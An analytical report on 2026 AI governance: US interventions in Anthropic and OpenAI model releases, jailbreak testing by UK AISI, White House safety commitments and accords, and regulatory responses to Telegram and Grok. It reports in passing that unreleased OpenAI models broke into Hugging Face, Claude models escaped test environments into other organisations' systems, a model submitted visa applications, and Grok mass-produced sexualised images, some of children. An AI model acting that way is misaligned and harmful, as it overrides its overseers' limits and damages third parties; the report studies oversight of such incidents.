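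### Which changes OpenAI made

In an interview on the day of the release (transcript in CNBC, 2026), Altman said that government testers would find something and OpenAI would either fix it or explain why it thought the behaviour was good. He said, "We made many changes through the process," but did not name any.

OpenAI published one system card for the preview and another for the public release, so outsiders can compare the two. The table is based on these cards, *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

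| | 26 June card | 9 July card |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that watch the model's internal activity and can interrupt an answer | Included | Included |
| Automated search for universal jailbreaks | Over 700,000 GPU hours | Over 700,000 GPU hours |
| Strictness of Sol's cyber safeguards | No comparison with earlier models | A "more conservative approach" that blocks about ten times more potentially harmful activity than on earlier models |
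| Outside testing of the safeguards | Mentioned briefly | Four private groups and UK AISI, with results |
| Share of risky cyber material that the monitoring system caught in tests | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Access to the riskier cyber abilities for vetted users | Identity checks | Identity checks, stronger account security and steps to restrict high-risk organisations and places |

The most important technical safeguards were therefore in place before the preview began, so the government's tests in those two weeks cannot have produced them. The stricter blocking and the tighter rules for vetted users are the changes most likely to have been made during the preview. But the tenfold figure compares GPT-5.6 with earlier models, not with the preview, so some or all of the increase may have come before 26 June. The monitoring system's score hardly changed, which suggests OpenAI changed what it blocks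 more than how well it detects danger.

The July card does not credit any of the safeguards to the US government, but it does describe how UK AISI, the British testing body, influenced them. UK AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI worked to fix each problem it reported. In every round UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks, often within hours. Its testers could read the monitor's reasoning and see how it had classified each message, which real attackers could not do. Even so, UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks after the launch.

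Altman may well be right about the "many changes", because labs have good reason not to publish every weakness they repair. But no particular change can be matched to a request from an American official.

### Whether the models became safer

The direct benefit in Anthropic's case was probably small. The company tested less capable models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All the models it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. An attacker who could no longer use the technique on Fable 5 could therefore have got the same help elsewhere. Opus 4.8, which now receives the blocked requests, could also do what the report described.

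Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published this assessment. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards that Fable 5 had when another part of the same department forced it off the market.

There are two reasons not to dismiss the government's worry entirely. First, Anthropic chose the comparison models and ran the tests, and Amazon's report is not public. Second, a technique that unlocks only harmless tasks today may also help an attacker find a way to unlock dangerous ones, and officials could not know on 12 June how far it could go. That could justify an urgent investigation, perhaps even a short suspension. It is harder to see why a fix for one narrow technique needed more than two weeks of negotiation.

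The shutdown also harmed safety, because the organisations with access to Mythos 5 had been using it to find and repair flaws in their own systems, and they lost it for two weeks. Nobody has estimated how many flaws went unrepaired.

For GPT-5.6, the delay may have been more useful than any change that officials requested. The four private groups started testing on 3 June and continued for more than a month, and OpenAI fixed everything they found before the public launch. If OpenAI had released the model to everyone on 26 June, that testing would have been unfinished. It is unclear whether OpenAI had planned to do this. When it announced the preview, it said the release was limited because of the government's request, but elsewhere it explained the phased release by the model's greater abilities and the uncertainty of its own tests.

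Officials had grounds for concern about GPT-5.6. In UK AISI's simulated company network, Sol completed the whole attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. A two-week delay gave the testers time to look for more ways around the safeguards, but it did not reduce the model's capabilities.

The interventions had no visible effect on dangers other than hacking. Without its outer filters, Sol gave a safe answer to 94.3% of the most severe biology prompts in OpenAI's tests, slightly down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5. Those filters would catch some of the unsafe answers. The 94.3% figure was the same in both cards, so pressure from officials worried about cyberattacks evidently did not change it.

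### Security concern or political leverage

Many people suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk three months before the export controls, and Just Security notes that some observers connected the two. In the spring, the White House had also reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. According to Kahn, it did not examine OpenAI's programme for sharing GPT-5.5 in the same way, although that model was almost as capable.

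The comparison with GPT-5.6 strengthens the suspicion. Anthropic lost both its new models over a narrow bypass, when no tester had found a universal one. OpenAI received only a request, and then released its model even though UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. Anthropic had also worked with the US government and UK AISI to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but this did not protect the company three days later.

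Officials also restrained OpenAI within two weeks, despite its much better relations with the administration. Mythos 5 appeared slightly more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the government had some reason to treat Anthropic more strictly. It lifted the controls on Anthropic after a technical repair, and there is no public sign that it asked for a political favour or looser terms on military use. The most likely explanation is that officials were truly worried about hacking, and that their bad relationship with Anthropic made them quicker to use a legal order where a phone call might have been enough. The role of the bad relationship is a guess, because neither the letter nor the evidence behind it is public.

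Critics also objected to the government's method, regardless of its motive. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the United States had been licensing models informally since Mythos, with no consistent rules or clear limits on state power. If officials do not publish their criteria for approval, a company they dislike cannot prove that they treated it unfairly.

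Such a system also makes innocent dealings look suspicious. In early July, while OpenAI was waiting to release GPT-5.6, news reports claimed that it had proposed giving the government a 5% stake. Altman told CNBC that the reports contained many inaccuracies and that any stake would be completely separate from regulation. There is no evidence that he was wrong about the separation, but the same administration was deciding which customers could use his product. A published standard for release would have made his assurance much easier to believe.

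In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It argued that applying the Fable 5 standard to the whole industry would stop nearly every new model, because no developer can make a model completely resistant to bypasses. UK AISI's results for GPT-5.6 support this argument.

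### The August framework

The June order had given the agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary review process. On 4 August White House staff presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The staff did not plan to publish it, so most of what is known comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day government review, it limits which employees can use a model and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, and no single office is in charge. They encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

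Testing a nearly finished model gives more realistic results, because its abilities and safeguards will hardly change before customers get it. But this does little about accidents during development. OpenAI's unreleased experimental models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and a review that starts a month before launch would have come too late.

The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. This is odd from a safety point of view, because testing before release matters more for open models, which nobody can withdraw or add a classifier to once people have downloaded them. But the exclusion has practical reasons. The strongest open models come from Chinese labs that an American framework cannot bind, and strict rules at home might only weaken their American competitors. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, an advocate of open models, had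 met Trump and Lutnick the week before, though nobody has shown that he influenced the framework.

The exclusion of open-weight models may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials at the same meeting told companies they were considering including them. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller labs and open-source developers feared that rules discussed with a handful of dominant firms would entrench those firms' closed models.

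People who wanted more oversight also criticized the secrecy. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called it "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". It is reasonable to keep the hacking tests secret, since publishing them would help developers train their models to pass and might give attackers ideas. Those reasons don't apply to the definition of a covered model, the rights of companies or how officials choose trusted partners. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), even American allies did not know whether they would qualify for early access.

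The framework is voluntary only if companies can decline to take part without consequences. The White House says they can, and cites the June order. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, but it does not forbid officials from using other laws to impose it. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic using powers from export law.

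Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes how much machinery it creates. No frontier lab is publicly known to have refused. Google gave the government access to a model with cyber abilities before releasing it in July, without any reported threat. A company that has watched Commerce shut down a competitor's product does not need a threat to cooperate. For the largest labs, the review is probably legally voluntary but close to compulsory in practice. Smaller companies outside the framework face little pressure from it.

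OpenAI went through the process again with its next major model, Astra, the first it rated "critical" for cyber risk. In early September, Altman called the government's voluntary review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

The government put formal pressure on Anthropic through a licence requirement, and informal pressure on OpenAI through a request backed by Lutnick's warning. It wanted Anthropic to keep its two models from foreigners while officials examined the bypass, and it wanted OpenAI to sell only to customers officials had approved until the agencies finished testing.

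Anthropic shut down both models on 12 June, trained a new classifier and restored Fable 5 on 1 July. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, then released it on 9 July with stricter blocking and tighter limits on access to its riskier abilities. Anthropic would very probably have dealt with the Amazon report anyway, since it routinely updates its classifiers, but it would not have withdrawn the models to do it. OpenAI would have done most of its testing even without the request and might have released the model gradually, though it clearly did not want officials approving its customers.

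The limits on access ended as soon as the government withdrew them. The new classifier's effect may also shrink with time, because Anthropic planned to reduce its false alarms. Government review before release has lasted longer, and was still going on in September, shortly before companies signed a broader accord at the White House on the 29th. The Commerce Department could also still have sent another letter at that time.

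## Safety commitments signed at the White House in 2023 and 2026

Six AI companies signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Seven had made similar promises to President Biden in July 2023, and four of them also signed the 2026 accord. Both sets of promises are voluntary. Researchers have checked how well companies kept the 2023 promises, which gives some idea of what to expect from the new ones.

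### The eight promises of July 2023

The first companies to sign were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe eight commitments:

1. Have staff and outsiders attack the company's models to look for dangers, such as help with weapons or hacking (red-teaming).
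2. Share information with governments and other companies about dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop ways to mark or trace sound and images made by AI.
6. Publish what models can do, where they fall short and what safety tests found.
7. Research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
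8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people learn about the technology.

Red-teaming and protecting model weights are directly relevant to preventing severe harm. Building AI to detect cancer is a worthy aim but hardly a safety measure.

The companies had reason to expect regulation regardless of what they did. When the White House announced the commitments, it was already preparing an executive order and said it would pursue legislation. The companies said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Biden signed the order in October 2023, but Congress never passed a general law on frontier models. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the commitments, so they still apply by their own terms.

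Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company behind the frontier could have signed it without promising much. In September 2023 the White House changed the commitments to cover models more powerful than the signing company's own best model.

### How well companies kept them

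Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded as in the original document. The promise about risks to society, for example, became four indicators covering trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and the protection of children. A company earned a point if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Leaks and press reports did not count.

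Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording. For instance, it is hard to say when a company has done enough to "advance privacy".

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 points out of 30, and Apple did worst, with four.

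| Signed | Scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | |

Adobe's 37% is probably a misprint for 50%, the only score that fits the averages in the study.

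The companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the lab's filters, yet 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of three points. The study reports the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the lower figure matches the individual scores.

A company that scored zero published no adequate evidence that it protected its model weights, but it may still have protected them. The companies promised the public information only in the sixth commitment, and a detailed account of a lab's defences could help a thief. Some of the 11 companies also developed few models of their own, so they had little to protect. But for each of the three indicators on weights, at least one company published enough to satisfy it, so the others could probably have disclosed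 more without much danger.

The method can also produce scores that are too high. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies got the points without making any models that produced either. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

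It is even harder to tell whether the commitments changed what companies did. The study has no comparison group of companies that did not sign, and its search for evidence went back to the start of 2023, before any company had signed. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories scored higher because they already did more of what the commitments described. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would do that anyway to attract customers.

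The 2023 commitments more plausibly affected how companies share information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for such sharing, based on their 2024 testing agreements with the body now called CAISI. Those agreements outlasted the administration that obtained them. The 2023 promise may have made the agreements easier to negotiate, though neither company's motive is certain.

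Other checks on the commitments are less thorough. A year after the first signing, a reporter for MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the article found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and public reporting. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index is more recent than either, but it grades companies on safety in general rather than on these commitments.

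Wang and colleagues mainly criticize the lack of any system for monitoring the commitments. They recommend that future commitments be precise, suit each company's business and have results the public can check, for example through a report six months after signing.

### Who wrote the 2026 accord

By September 2026, several labs had lost control of models during tests. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had also disclosed a testing incident. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that some developers were calling for the industry to slow down, and that Anthropic's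 Dario Amodei was the most insistent.

But the accord was largely the industry's own work. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation Mark Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that he was sitting next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at the dinner, which was for President Xi. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent round a draft before the executives had lunch with Trump on 29 September. Huang gathered support among the guests. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

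Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments, but neither signed Trump's accord. Their reasons are not public. Neither is known to have suffered for it, so refusing the accord was apparently much safer than refusing the Pentagon's contract terms.

Wu's defence of regulatory threats implies that companies will write their own rules if they expect worse ones from the government. But there was little threat of federal regulation. Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation on AI, that Congress was deadlocked, and that Johnson considered the House's earlier proposals "rendered obsolete" by technical progress. In 2023, the White House had at least been preparing an executive order.

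The companies had more to fear from investigations and lawsuits than from Trump. California's attorney general was investigating OpenAI, and plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face attack accused the company of breaking the state's computer fraud law. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Outside audits might reassure investors and judges as well as the president. Incidents, lawsuits and a planned share sale probably explain the companies' interest in promising such audits at least as well as anything Trump did, although he gave them the occasion to make the promise together.

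### What the accord requires

The document is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" here means AI. Trump signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to use the new term, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. All of these companies except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments. The text is about a page long, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. Each company must set up four layers of control:

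1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
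4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They wrote that it might eventually make sense to write these steps into law, but that they would take them either way.

Zuckerberg had experience of a similar arrangement. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a privacy case against Facebook with an order that required an internal privacy programme, an outside assessor and an independent privacy committee of the board. The accord has much of the same structure, but it cannot be enforced in court as the FTC's order could.

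The accord's structure suits the incidents that led to it. The 2023 promises were mainly about making products safe before release, but the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. The accord also covers training, which the August framework for government review does not. Reporting directly to the board could also help, since OpenAI's existing safety committee had depended on managers to tell it what had gone wrong.

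The accord is much weaker on what should happen after an auditor finds a problem. The company must fix the problem, but the accord sets no level of danger at which the company must stop training or delay a release. It does not define "robust" controls. The auditors report to the board, and the company need not publish their findings or send them to the government. The accord also does not cover the protection of model weights, the area where companies scored worst under the 2023 commitments.

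By Wang and colleagues' standards, the accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it is aimed at companies that train and deploy frontier models. Nvidia, which mostly makes chips, fits that description less well than the others. The accord is little more precise than the earlier promises, and it is arguably worse on public verification, since companies promised in 2023 to publish the results of their safety tests.

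### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding". He explained that the companies' survival is at stake if something goes wrong and that "They're really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Johnson described the commitments as voluntary. Neither the accord nor the White House set any penalty for breaking them.

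The companies seem unable to police each other. The accord gives Google no right to inspect OpenAI's tests, and each company shares only what it chooses to at the regular meetings. A rival could gain customers by exposing another lab's failure, but several signatories had recently had failures of their own.

Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between labs can reduce the risks. Pascal is right that a moral obligation gives a lab little reason to fall months behind a competitor. The promise could still have some legal effect. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, and a lab that publicly promised an independent audit but never arranged one might face a similar claim.

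The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord "a start". David Sacks, advising Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president's leadership. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reads this as declaring the job done. Amodei had been asking for slower development, but nothing in the accord's text slows it.

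### The task force under Jay Clayton

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC. Clayton became chair. The vice chairs were Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic.

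The task force first acted after an incident at Anthropic. A model that the company was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

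That system could do more for safety than the accord's text does, because officials would learn about failures that the accord lets a company keep to itself. Michael is an awkward choice, though, because he wrote the memo that called Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company is still fighting that designation in court. That dispute gives Anthropic a reason to disclose as little as possible about the mistakes it must report to him.

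The task force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists them as cyberattacks, including those on vital infrastructure; biological threats and other technology with both peaceful and harmful uses; and companies' control of, and responsibility for, their models. New laws and rules did not come up at the meeting. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord.

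Clayton's office cannot fine an AI company or license a model. But the FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, and the Pentagon has shown that it will exclude a supplier. Companies therefore have some reason to heed a warning signed by the task force's leaders, even though it specifies no penalty.

### The December deadlines

The September accord contained no dates. On 3 December the task force met the signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and agreed on some dates with them. The table follows Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

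| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is keeping to the accord |

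Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. That seems fair, because officials called the companies back after nine weeks and got dates from them, and the 2023 commitments had no comparable follow-up. Anyone can check at the end of December whether a company has named an auditor.

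However, the deadlines mostly cover setup. There is no deadline for an auditor to finish an assessment, and the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* commits companies only to "aim" to hold the board meeting. The companies also write their own minimum standards. A lab could meet every deadline and still have poor controls and an auditor who has only just started work.

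### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two labs gave outsiders access soon after signing. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

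In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements are a real step towards the accord's third layer. They go beyond it on publication, because the accord does not require an auditor to publish anything. Someone inside the company can also notice problems that a tester with access only to a finished model would miss. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority, whereas METR is there with Anthropic's permission.

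It is unclear whether the accord led to either arrangement. Anthropic's announcement came 16 days after the signing, which is little time to agree on access, confidentiality and publication from scratch. In February, the company had promised outside review of some of its risk reports. In June, four private groups had started testing the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and after the Hugging Face attack OpenAI had asked California to require independent audits. OpenAI announced its assessors in the same month that California sued it. Both labs were therefore moving towards closer outside scrutiny before Trump's lunch, and the accord may at most have sped up that move or influenced how they presented it.

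Companies that had weaker safety practices before the accord, such as xAI, will provide a better test of its effect. xAI scored near the bottom of the Future of Life Institute's index. If SpaceX hires a capable auditor by the end of December and gives it real access to xAI's models, the accord will be a likely reason.

Both presidents used informal leverage. In 2023 Biden's White House invited the companies in, amid talk of an order and legislation. In 2026 Trump held a lunch, and a task force whose members have formal powers later issued warnings. Biden's White House wanted testing, security and openness about risks, while Trump wanted the companies to police themselves and left most of the detail to them.

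By the end of 2024, the 2023 signatories had published evidence for about half of what they had promised. Anthropic expanded outside access in October 2026, OpenAI did so in November, and all six signatories of the 2026 accord accepted deadlines in December. The leading labs would probably have done most of their testing and reporting without the 2023 promises, and Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have brought in assessors without the 2026 accord. The signatories would have been less likely to agree on a shared deadline for hiring an auditor without the White House.

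Some of what companies did after 2023 survived the change of president, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing agreements with the government. The accord is too recent to judge. The task force's 120 days end about two weeks after the last deadline, and nobody has yet said who will check on the companies after that.

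## Arrests, blocking orders and ministerial summonses outside the US and China

Governments outside the United States and China mostly deal with AI labs based abroad, which need little from them except customers. These governments can still block a lab's service, fine the lab, arrest a visiting executive or ask managers to explain themselves. France arrested the head of the messaging app Telegram in August 2024. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, and the next month a Canadian minister summoned OpenAI. All three companies made changes within weeks, but of very different kinds.

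### Pavel Durov's arrest and Telegram's new policy

French police arrested Pavel Durov, Telegram's founder and chief executive, at Le Bourget airport near Paris on 24 August 2024. Four days later he was charged with twelve offences, including complicity in running an online platform that enabled illegal transactions, according to Oneytrust's *Telegram about to disclose private information to Authorities!* (2024). A judge released him on bail but barred him from leaving France. Chinese officials later similarly kept the founders of Manus from leaving China, though Durov at least knew the charges against him and could contest them in court.

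France held Telegram's chief executive personally responsible for what users did with his product. Telegram does not develop AI models, but an AI lab's executives could one day face the same treatment.

On 23 September, 30 days after the arrest, Telegram rewrote its privacy policy. It had previously promised to reveal a user's details only if a court order confirmed that the user was a terror suspect. The new wording, quoted in Schneider's *Telegram expands cooperation with authorities beyond the scope of terrorism* (2024), covers anyone who is "a suspect in a case involving criminal activities", provided those activities also break Telegram's terms of service. Fordham IPLJ's *Change Under Pressure* (2024) notes that the policy still does not commit Telegram to disclosure. Telegram does its own legal analysis of each request and then "may" disclose a phone number and an IP address, but not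 messages.

404 Media's *Telegram Changes Policy, Says It Will Provide User Data to Authorities* calls the policy change a dramatic switch. Durov played it down, writing on 2 October that Telegram had been able to share criminals' IP addresses and phone numbers since 2018 and that the update only made its policy the same everywhere, according to CryptoSlate's *Telegram CEO confirms sharing criminals’ IP addresses with authorities since 2018*. Pixel Envy's *Pavel Durov Is an Unreliable Narrator* compares his posts from those weeks and leaves open how far to believe him.

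Telegram's own figures partly support both accounts. In India, its largest market, it granted 2,461 requests for user data in the first quarter of 2024, before the arrest, so Durov was right that it already cooperated with some governments. But in France it granted four requests in the first quarter, six in the second, 210 in the third and 673 in the fourth. In the United States it granted 14 requests affecting 108 users in the first nine months of the year, and 886 requests affecting 2,145 users in the last three.

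Some of this increase must have come from police sending more requests, because they had more reason to ask once they expected an answer. Durov also said more European authorities had begun sending their requests to the correct address, but that cannot explain the rise in American requests from about five a quarter to nearly 900. The arrest very probably changed how Telegram treated Western police forces.

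Handing over a phone number helps the police find a suspect after a crime, and it may deter some criminals. But it does not remove images of child abuse or close channels that sell drugs, so the policy change is better described as compliance than as a safety measure. Telegram moved closer to safety that December when, after refusing for years, it joined the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose lists of known child abuse images help platforms block them.

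The same policy could harm dissidents. In many countries it is a crime to insult the president or organise a protest, and a phone number is enough to identify the person behind an anonymous channel. Dissidents have some protection because the suspected crime must also violate Telegram's terms and the company reviews each order. But users have to trust Telegram to refuse orders from a government that can arrest its staff or block its service, and Durov's own case shows how hard refusing can be.

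The French case was still open in July 2026, when investigating judges questioned Durov for the fourth time, for more than six hours. His lawyers said that nearly two years of investigation had produced no evidence for the charges, according to an AFP report relayed by Vesti, a Russian state news site. Durov has not become generally compliant. He had earlier said that Telegram would leave France rather than meet some of the French authorities' other demands.

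### How many sexualised images Grok made

Musk's AI company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owned the social network X, where users can prompt Grok in public threads. In December 2025, xAI gave all users tools to create and edit images, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Anyone could then reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to undress the person in it, and Grok would post the result in the same thread.

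*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains why this was new. Making and publishing such an image used to require a special tool, a photo of the victim, a private place to make the fake and a separate site to publish it on, whereas on X it took only one public request.

Requests for Grok images surged after 31 December, when Musk shared one of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. The New York Times, which published the article, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, separately estimated how many were sexualised.

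| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000, with two AI models and some checks by hand | A random sample of 20,000, with help from AI |
| People counted | Women | Women, men and children |
| Share sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million, including about 23,000 of children |

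According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and scaled that share up to the total. With a sample this large, sampling error alone would change the result by only about 1% in either direction. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images. Given sampling error, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

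The choice of definition affects these estimates more than chance does. CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and it did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the images may show invented people, or users who asked for a picture of themselves. The Times figure of 1.8 million is safer because it is deliberately conservative, but it does not show whether anyone consented either. For comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

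### Which pressure came before which restriction

The table lists the main government actions beside the company's own steps. Ofcom is Britain's communications regulator, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's law on online platforms.

| 2026 | Governments | xAI, X and Musk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Paris prosecutors add the images to an existing inquiry into X; India gives X 72 hours to report on what it is doing about them | |
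| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X and asks for an explanation | |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to preserve its internal documents about Grok | X limits image creation by Grok's account to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | | xAI bars all users, including paying ones, from using Grok's X account to edit real people into revealing clothing |
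| 26 January | The Commission opens a formal investigation under the DSA | |
| 3 February | French police search X's Paris office, and prosecutors summon Musk | |
| 20 April | | Musk does not appear for questioning |
| 7 May | Paris prosecutors open a judicial investigation | |

When X put image creation behind a paywall, several governments had asked questions but none had blocked anything. The paywall greatly reduced the number of images, but X was now selling the ability to make them. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called this an insult. She reminded xAI that British law allows services to be blocked, and promised Ofcom the government's full support if it used that power, according to NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*.

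The broader restriction came four days after Indonesia's block and two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, too close together to say which mattered most. In the United States, California's attorney general announced an investigation on the day of the restriction, and campaigners wanted Apple and Google to remove the apps from their stores. Together, these pressures very probably led to the restriction.

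The European Commission's formal investigation, the Paris search and Musk's summons came after the January restrictions, so they cannot have caused them. They may have discouraged the company from reversing the restrictions.

The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence after its merger into Musk's rocket company, told the Associated Press that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police. But it introduced the paywall eight days after Musk's bikini post, and restricted paying users six days after that. On 6 January, while the images were spreading, X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. The company would probably have added some limits eventually, but it had little commercial reason to hurry.

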